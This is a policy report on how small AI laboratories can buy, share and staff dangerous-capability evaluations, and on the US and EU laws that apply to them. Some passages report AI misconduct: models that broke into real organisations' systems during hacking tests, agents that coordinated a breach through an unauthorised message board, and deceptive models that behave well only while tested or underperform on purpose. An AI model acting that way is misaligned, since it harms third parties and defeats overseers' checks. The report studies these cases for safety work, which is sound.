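A laboratory can reply that somebody else would soon have taken the same step, and this is often true. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model, the day before Beam's weights came out, so attackers would have lost little if Reflection had cancelled its release. But if every developer makes this reply, nobody is responsible for the combined effect of their releases. Comparing new models with a fixed one, such as the best open model of January 2026, would show the accumulated change. An absolute threshold would be better, because it would also apply if the fixed model was already too dangerous.

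### When a small laboratory reaches the frontier

The marginal risk argument no longer holds once a new model is more capable than every model already available. A developer that publishes its weights reaches this point when its model passes the best open model, even if closed models are still far ahead, because the developers of closed models can filter requests and close accounts. AISI estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so a small laboratory can lose the use of this argument months before it catches up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

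Thinking Machines released Inkling's weights on the day the model launched, when it was already training more powerful successors. The company acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It proposes giving access first to defenders and vetted researchers, then to the public under monitoring, and only then releasing downloadable weights. At the intermediate stages, it could offer fine-tuning on its own machines, see what users attempt, and withdraw access if necessary.

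Staged access suits a company with few evaluators because outsiders do some of the testing, and the company can delay the irreversible step until it has the evidence. Someone still has to choose the users, monitor them and investigate what they report. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop.

The company is also studying whether removing certain documents from a model's training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Early research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects suggests that this lowers scores on harmful tasks without affecting unrelated abilities. A capable model might still work out some of the missing knowledge, or an attacker might restore it through fine-tuning. The laboratory would have to test for both. Without a comparable open model to cite, it could no longer rely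 on the marginal risk argument, so it would need the thresholds, human baselines and specialists it had previously done without.

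## What third-party evaluators can supply

A small laboratory can get some of the expertise it lacks from third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), they can check a developer's own tests and reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer is short of. A company with five safety employees mostly needs the skills and staff. But the Forum says outside work cannot replace a developer's own processes, and few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely.

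### Who tests what

The table lists the main evaluators of dangerous capabilities.

| Evaluator | Main subject | Source of money | Developers or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, AI research and loss of control | Donations and a small European AI Office contract | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend | Investors and some philanthropy | "All major labs" in 2025, by its own account; Thinking Machines |
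| SecureBio | Biology | Nonprofit; OpenAI offers its assessors payment | OpenAI; supplies tests to Anthropic |
| Irregular | Hacking | Commercial company | OpenAI |
| AISI | Biology, hacking, autonomy and safeguards | UK government | 30 models between 2023 and 2025 |
| CAISI | National security risks, including hidden behaviours in foreign models | US government | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Other firms do narrower work. FAR.AI tested whether Inkling helps with weapons and hacking, EquiStamp builds custom tests, and Frontier Design Group runs planning exercises in biology.

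METR accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing from them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or computing credits regardless of what they find, and some decline the payment. In January, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a form of company that can take investment while committing to a social mission. It said a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also building products to monitor coding agents.

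### Whether a small developer gets a place

Thinking Machines found four organisations to test Inkling, so a start-up can get outside testing. But none of the main evaluators promises to test every developer's models. METR gives priority to measurements that will help someone assess risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. By May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, so even the largest developers can't count on getting one.

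Every model that METR added to its public list between December 2025 and May 2026 came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In 2025 it had also measured open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Such measurements give later developers a comparison, but a result that comes after the weights are public can't change the decision to release them.

Apollo Research also gives priority to frontier companies. In a job advertisement, it described running tests every couple of weeks on models from the major laboratories it works with. A newcomer would have to fit around that schedule. It would probably have the best chance of getting an evaluation if it booked months ahead, was about to release a model more capable than existing open ones, and could show that the results would affect the release.

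### Days instead of weeks

Even a developer that secures an outside evaluation may not get a thorough one. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. They often shared a single, rate-limited connection to the model, and longer tests were raising their computing bills. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, said the problem was that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

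*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they lack time to write new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs.

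A cap on usage can waste much of a short testing period. Suppose an evaluator needs 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens each, and the developer allows 10 million tokens a minute, including text the model rereads. The runs would take about three and a half days if the evaluator had the whole allowance, or two weeks if it shared the allowance equally with three others.

A small laboratory with a large chip contract can easily improve on this by giving each evaluator a separate connection and paying the roughly $42,500 that those runs would cost. Finding four weeks in the release schedule is harder. If the laboratory keeps training the model during that time, the evaluators may test a model quite different from the one it releases. It should either stop changing the model or reserve a few days to retest the final version.

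### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access, which combine what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. All three assume at least 20 working days.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model, including versions that rarely refuse; read its reasoning; switch off filters | Outline of the training data; system prompt; how the safeguards work | Basic assurance for a minor update or a low-risk model |
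| AL2, "grey-box" | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probability of each output token | Methods behind the developer's own tests | A better estimate of the model's full ability, for a release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | All of AL2, plus full access to the model's internal activity and custom training objectives | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate assessment, for a release that depends on the result |

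Token probabilities can make a test more precise. If a model picks a dangerous answer 10% of the time, an evaluator who samples 100 answers has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the test is a multiple-choice question that the model answers in one token, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 10% directly. This doesn't work for a long hacking task, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every route to success.

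Fine-tuning matters more to a laboratory that plans to publish its weights. An AL1 test can support a claim about what people can do with the model if they only write prompts and add tools. Evaluators need at least AL2 to support a claim about what people can do by retraining it, unless the laboratory does the retraining itself and lets them examine the method.

At AL3, evaluators can look for signs inside a model that it is underperforming on purpose. Such checks matter more as models learn to recognise tests. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model that knows it is being tested could behave well for the evaluators and differently afterwards. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. They based the levels on public information, so companies may have given more access in private.

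A developer that intends to publish its weights could offer evaluators white-box access more readily than OpenAI or Anthropic, since everyone will be able to inspect the model's internals after the release. It still has to prevent the weights from leaking before it has decided to release them. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A laboratory can avoid that risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting evaluators work there or through a restricted interface.

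More access helps only if evaluators have time to use it. A team with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. Access to token probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because evaluators then need fewer samples.

### The security burden on both sides

An evaluator that tests models for several developers is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) described two attacks on it that year. In the March attack, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A bug in the app had silently disabled its login check, which let an attacker in. The attacker asked one of the agents for the key to a model developer's service and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. That is as much as the earlier estimate for all the computing in a full evaluation round, including fine-tuning.

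METR missed the theft because its tests normally use enormous numbers of tokens and produce many strange errors. The developer had supplied the credits free, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. A small laboratory that gives evaluators access should set its own limit and watch for unusual use.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models used AI agents to probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. METR had accidentally put some sensitive data from non-public models in a database that outsiders could reach through a bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained the data, but during its investigation it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive material. A similar shutdown during a test could delay every developer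 using the evaluator.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and paid an outside firm to attack them. It already had strict rules on who could know what. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved in testing a non-public model know which model it is, and they refer to it by a codename.

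The developer has at least as much security work to do as the evaluator. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They matched seven kinds of security risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls, giving 21 sets of measures. The developer is solely responsible for eight of these and shares the other 13 with the evaluator. It has to provide all the technical controls, such as sealed environments, strong login checks and accounts that expire automatically.

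They rate letting outsiders modify a model as the riskiest form of access, but they also see some risk in ordinary queries, because someone could use the answers to train a copy. That risk matters little to a company about to give the model away, though the low-refusal version, the red-teaming transcripts and the training data remain sensitive.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as private test sets, which lose their value if the developer can train on them (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). The laboratory may therefore have to promise not to keep the evaluators' prompts. But if an agent does something dangerous, the laboratory can't easily investigate without those records. One solution is for the evaluator to keep the full record and agree in advance when the laboratory may see it.

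Records matter a great deal in hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third-party test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces this to a misconfiguration in that environment. A customer that had asked only for a score might never have learned of the break-ins.

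Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a similar problem, in which models acting on real systems mostly believed they were in a simulation. Irregular is introducing stricter rules for setting up its tests. OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers, covering internet access, isolation, passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly to report an incident. A small laboratory should settle these points in the contract, along with its right to stop a run.

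### What to buy, share and keep

The table divides an evaluation round into work that a small laboratory can buy, work it can share with other developers, and work it has to do itself.

| Step | Buy | Share | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and warning lines | Specialist advice | General descriptions of each threat | Applying them to this model and release |
| Building tests | Biology questions and cyber ranges | Private task sets and human baselines | Tests based on unpublished research |
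| Elicitation | Red-teaming and outside scaffolds | Prompting methods | The low-refusal version, fine-tuning and advice on how the model behaves |
| Running tests | Hacking and autonomy runs | Test software | Power to stop a run; checking samples of transcripts |
| Human studies | Expert panels and graders | Laboratory trials | Providing the model |
| Review | Repeating key tests; checking methods and reasoning | Standards for reports | Answering questions and fixing faults |
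| Decisions | None | None | Internal use, release and safeguards |

The laboratory should buy review before the test runs begin, so that if a reviewer finds that a hacking test measures only puzzle-solving, there is still time to change it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers who repeat tests concentrate on surprising results and those close to a threshold. This takes much less time than repeating every test.

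Laboratories can reduce the work of building tests by sharing it. In the earlier estimates, 34 of the 83 person-weeks of one-off work go into hacking challenges, tasks from recent vulnerabilities, cyber ranges and research tasks. If five laboratories shared that work equally, each would do about seven person-weeks and save 27. An outside evaluator should hold the finished tests. If the laboratories held them, one laboratory's training team could get the answers. The other four would still face the same questions but could no longer trust that laboratory's results as a comparison.

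Outside evaluators can't supply knowledge of the laboratory's own training run. Only its staff know whether the model was trained on tasks like those in the test, or whether a particular failure started after a change in training. The outside review of gpt-oss relied on OpenAI to explain its fine-tuning. A small laboratory would also need someone who could explain its training to reviewers, and engineers who could act on their recommendations.

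Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their training runs than an outsider could, but argues that evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming and spread the cost over several developers. This would work well for small laboratories that couldn't each justify hiring a specialist, but Apollo says it depends on outside assessment becoming normal practice.

### The staff a customer still needs

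Charnock and colleagues warn that outside access requires work from a developer's own staff, who may lack the time or experience to set up the safeguards. They suggest appointing one person to manage communication with the evaluators. The figures in the following estimate are judgements, and they assume that the laboratory buys nearly all its tests and gives several evaluators four weeks with each model.

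| Work inside the laboratory | Person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Threat model, warning lines and scope of the tests (once) | 6 |
| Contracts and security checks on evaluators (once) | 5 |
| Separate connections, expiring accounts and monitoring (once) | 9 |
| Coordinating the evaluators (per round) | 4 |
| Technical support during testing (per round) | 2 |
| Low-refusal version and help with elicitation (per round) | 3 |
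| Checking transcripts and results (per round) | 4 |
| Interpretation and recommendations (per round) | 3 |

A laboratory that hires an outside evaluator still spends 20 person-weeks of its own staff's time on setup and 16 on each round of testing. A first year with two rounds therefore takes 52 person-weeks, or the work of 1.1 people. Worst-case fine-tuning adds 12 person-weeks a round and raises the figure to 1.7 people. If the laboratory did the testing itself, it would need 3.9 people without the fine-tuning or 4.4 with it. Allowing a fifth of staff time for meetings and other duties, a laboratory that hires an evaluator needs a team of between 1.4 and 2.1 people.

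Outsourcing therefore replaces the work of just under three people at the laboratory. At the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for a technical post, that work would cost about $1 million a year, before the evaluator's overheads and profit. Finding an available evaluator would probably be harder than paying for one.

Three people would be a sensible minimum for the laboratory's evaluation team. The lead should have run evaluations before, because someone who hasn't can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The second should be an engineer who knows how the company trains its models, and the third should know enough biology to question a specialist's findings. If one of them left, the other two could keep a round of evaluations going, though they would need outside help with that person's subject. That would leave two of the laboratory's five safety employees for other work, such as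 training the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether outside testing starts too late

Some evaluators think that testing the finished model misses the most important period. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals could do damage during training or internal tests. In September 2026, Apollo pointed to the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than the stage at which evaluators normally receive a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

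Some third-party evaluators have already worked with laboratories for short periods. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises after the Hugging Face breach. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied agents that had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. The investigators had deep access, but only after the harm had occurred.

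Small laboratories are unlikely to get a permanent evaluator of this kind soon. Placing one person in each of ten laboratories would take two-fifths of METR's 25 technical staff.

Whether an outsourced final test comes in time depends on the threat. An amateur who wants help with a biological weapon can't use a model until the company releases it, so a thorough test just before release is early enough unless someone steals the model first. A model that acts on its own can cause harm as soon as engineers give it tools and a network connection. An outsourced final test doesn't cover that risk during the preceding months of development.

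A laboratory well behind the frontier has less to fear during those months, but one that competes with the best open models can't dismiss the problem. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking holds, then between November 2026 and February 2027 such a laboratory could be training a model with skills like those used in the July 2026 breach.

AISI suggests testing whenever a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer adds tools or other major features, and when outside advances make more of the model's ability accessible. A small company can do the first check itself. The 20 short runs that Jorgensen and colleagues used to tell successive generations of models apart would cost about $17 for each version, at $0.85 per million tokens. These runs can't rule out a dangerous ability, but they can show the staff that the model has become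 much more capable. The laboratory can then restrict the new version's tools and internet access the same day, and let its outside evaluators start work while training continues.

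## What the law demands of small developers

Most of this testing is voluntary for a small developer. Of the main American and European laws on frontier AI, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer with little revenue to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities. California, New York and Illinois regulate these developers too, but their risk assessment rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

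### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). That total includes the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

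A laboratory of one hundred can pass the first threshold without coming near the second. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

At $2.50 an hour, that is about $174 million, which Reflection AI pays for chips under its main contract in about five weeks.

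| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
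| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Same |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | The same rule for claims about following the framework |
| Safety staff | No retaliation for reporting serious dangers | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

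A small laboratory can comply by publishing seven basic facts about its model. It does not have to run any dangerous capability evaluations, or disclose that it ran none. Even large developers choose their own tests, though their frameworks must describe how they set and assess capability thresholds and how they use third parties, and the state can fine them for not following those frameworks.

The ban on misleading statements gives a small laboratory a reason to say little. If it announces after a superficial test that its model has no dangerous capabilities, it may break the law unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A laboratory that publishes nothing about its testing avoids that risk.

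The whistleblower rules may matter more in practice. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, including the five safety staff at the hypothetical laboratory. An evaluator could report managers to the state's attorney general if they released a model despite a test showing a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and could sue if the company retaliated.

SB 53 also limits the argument that a release adds little to existing risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Information from a model doesn't count if it is already publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A laboratory therefore can't use this exception merely because GLM-5.2 already gives the same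 answers. It could still argue that its own model would not contribute materially to the harm.

The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might then require further laws. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, partly to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced companies. A start-up with billions of dollars in chip contracts but almost no sales is well resourced yet not "large", so the department has good reason to reconsider the revenue test.

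### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by their use of computing, so a laboratory that spent heavily on training could have qualified even if it had no revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this definition with California's $500 million revenue test. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

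The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same seven-item report from small frontier developers as California does. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt further reporting requirements, so a small developer's duties could grow without another legislative vote.

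Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement also applies only to large frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

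The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds as California. An auditor checks whether the company has met the bill's requirements and how well its internal controls work, but doesn't have to repeat capability tests. The bill also gives a fast-growing company little time to prepare. A laboratory whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become "large" on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on April 1.

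### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law sets up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how these organizations qualify and when to suspend them.

The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a state-approved organization or undergo an audit to build or release a model in California. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also calls the system voluntary. The law does bind the state agency and the organizations it approves, which must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding. The organizations can charge market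 rates but can't make payment depend on what they find.

CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill creating a register of AI auditors. A small laboratory could still benefit from having a state-approved list of evaluators to choose from, although the list won't make more of them available. Under SB 813, a court can also consider an audit as evidence if somebody sues over harm, which gives a developer one legal reason to pay for an assessment.

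### What the EU requires

The AI Act has no revenue threshold for its rules on the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is a tenth of California's threshold, or about $17 million of computing under the same assumptions. Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning would alone have reached the EU threshold if Reflection's chips performed like H100s.

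A developer whose model reaches this line must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to an American company that offers its model in the EU, including by direct download. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk.

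The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The office can demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but, according to National Law Review, left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

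Article 55 doesn't specify how many people should test a model or for how long. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting its legal duties.

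Under the Code, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. One engineer testing a model on public biology questions would not meet that standard. Teams also need enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exceptions. A developer can do without them if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second could matter to a small laboratory that the main evaluators have no time for. The first is narrower than the argument Thinking Machines made for Inkling, because matching an open model that nobody has properly assessed would not be enough.

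Small companies get some help, but none of it removes their duty to evaluate. The Code allows for simpler reporting and lets them ask the AI Office for support. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that start-ups and other small firms will have priority in a new EU "sandbox", a programme for developing AI under a regulator's supervision.

### One laboratory under each law

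Suppose a New York laboratory has one hundred employees and annual revenue of €20 million, or roughly $23 million. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights worldwide in February 2027.

| Law | Must it evaluate the model? | Must outsiders test or audit it? | What else must it do? | Largest fine under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | Publish seven facts; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None |
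| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Publish the same facts; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois Act | No | No | Publish the same facts; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers | None |
| California SB 813 | No | No | Nothing | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes under the Code, with two exceptions | Notify the Commission; reduce risks; report incidents; secure the model | €15 million |

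Complying with the American laws would take the laboratory perhaps two person-weeks, mostly to set up a procedure for reporting incidents. To comply with EU law, it would need something close to the full testing programme. By the earlier estimates, a first round of testing with worst-case fine-tuning takes 143 person-weeks in-house, or 62% of its five safety employees' working time for a year. The EU's paperwork would take additional time.

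The EU AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a laboratory with revenue of €20 million could be fined up to three-quarters of it. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, so the AI Office would probably impose much less. But if the laboratory skips its tests and releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, the office can't undo the release.

The laboratory could avoid the EU rules by not offering the model in Europe. This is practical if it hosts the model itself, but much less so if it wants anyone to be able to download and share the weights.

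In the United States, the laboratory could become a "large" developer without growing itself if a company with more than $500 million in revenue bought control of it, because the states count affiliates' revenue.

### Bills before Congress

None of the main federal proposals is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, with the aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside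 AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. The last two could affect a small laboratory far more than any state law does, depending on which models and companies Congress covers. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

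### Whether small developers should be exempt

The main argument for exempting small companies is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The 4.4 evaluators estimated earlier for an open-weight laboratory well behind the frontier would be 4.4% of a staff of one hundred, while a frontier developer with 5,000 employees would need about 20, or 0.4%. Franklin argued for the FRONTIER Act by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

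David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar objection to a bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which defined frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will cross any fixed threshold.

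The strength of the cost argument depends on where the law sets its compute threshold. At the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for each technical post, 4.4 evaluators cost about $1.5 million a year. That is about 9% of the computing cost of a training run at 10²⁵ operations, but less than 1% at 10²⁶. A company that can pay for the larger run can pay for evaluators, even if it has no revenue. Finding evaluators is harder, and a law that suddenly required outside tests from every developer would lengthen the queue for the few organisations that run them.

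Revenue is also a practical way to decide which developers a law covers, because a company knows the figure every January and a regulator can check it. Nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone evaluates it, so if a law covered only dangerous models, regulators would need the evaluation results to decide which developers had to run evaluations.

On the other side, the harm a model can do depends on its abilities and who can use them, not on its developer's revenue. Revenue is an especially poor guide to the risk from open-weight models, because a developer can give a model to millions of people and earn almost nothing from it. Revenue also lags behind capability. A laboratory that released its first frontier model in January 2027 and earned $1 billion from it that year would not count as "large" until January 2028.

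The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that every model above a compute threshold should have to undergo third-party tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule because it could afford the tests more easily than its smaller rivals, but that doesn't affect the merits of the argument.

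Computing is an imperfect measure too. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. They can also train on text that a stronger model produced, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. SB 53 doesn't mention the computing that went into the stronger model. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some capable models and include some harmless ones.

These weaknesses are a reason to use a computing threshold to decide who must run a quick first test, and the results of that test to decide who must do more. A small laboratory could quickly compare every model above the threshold with one already judged safe, and would need specialists and outside evaluators only when the results were worrying. It could reasonably remain exempt from regulators' fees, yearly audits and quarterly summaries, which take staff time but don't test the model.

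AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The states have not yet required the most useful disclosure from small developers, which is a list of the dangerous capability evaluations they ran and the results, or a statement that they ran none. They could add this to the report as an eighth item for every frontier developer. It would take a laboratory a day or two, and anyone deciding whether to use the model would know how much it had been tested.

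## Who answers for the result when evaluation is outsourced

A laboratory that outsources its evaluations has to settle who runs the tests, who judges the results, who decides whether to release the model and who is liable if it causes harm. Running the tests is the easiest part to hand over. For example, Frontier Design Group organised the crop-defence exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, and independent experts graded the plans. Anthropic then decided which safeguards to apply.

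A company can outsource only part of the job of judging the results. An outside virologist can say whether a laboratory plan would work, but someone inside the company still has to combine that opinion with the hacking and autonomy results, and with what the company knows about its training data and release plans.

The release decision normally stays with the developer because only the developer controls the weights and can postpone the launch or add filters. The developer may also know of problems that the evaluator never saw. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to evaluate also stays with the company that provides the model, whoever runs the tests.

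Liability stays with the developer for a different reason. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't take away the rights of somebody the model later harms. It can only make the evaluator repay some of the developer's losses. If the contract capped that repayment at $2 million, it would cover 0.2% of the $1 billion of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether a careless evaluator is also liable to the victims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists clear liability rules among five things that credible outside auditing still needs.

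A badly written contract can blur this division. If it forbids release without the evaluator's approval, managers may treat that approval as the decision and stop asking what the tests left out. METR's template for developers behind the frontier carries some of this risk because it has a committee and an outside organisation make the final decision together. A laboratory that uses it should record separately who approved the release. Letting the evaluator choose the warning threshold can have a similar effect, since managers may take a score just under it as permission to release.

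### Contractors and auditors

A contractor fills a gap in the laboratory's skills and works to its instructions. An auditor checks whether the laboratory's claims are true, for people who will rely on them. Accountants already separate these roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the audit firm BABL AI, applies ISAE 3000, a general standard for such checks, to AI. The standard distinguishes the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the check and the practitioner who carries it out. A developer may do its own measuring or hire a technical expert to do it. The problem arises when that expert is also the practitioner and has to check their own measurements.

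OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026 include both kinds of work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is instead reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and will report to both the public and the company.

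The same organisation can end up both helping a company improve its safeguards and judging them. METR's *Updates* lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, the same year METR looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. Finding weaknesses helps Anthropic build better monitoring, but reviewing a risk report may require METR to say whether that monitoring is good enough, which is harder to do impartially after helping to improve it.

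A small laboratory is more tempted to have the same firm build and review a test, because it may find only one firm that understands how to test for hacking ability. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a separate reviewer catches half of those failures, the chance of missing the ability falls to 10%. If the firm that built the test also reviews it and catches only 10% of the failures, the chance is still 18%. These rates are assumptions, but a firm that overlooked an attack route while designing a test will probably overlook it again during the review.

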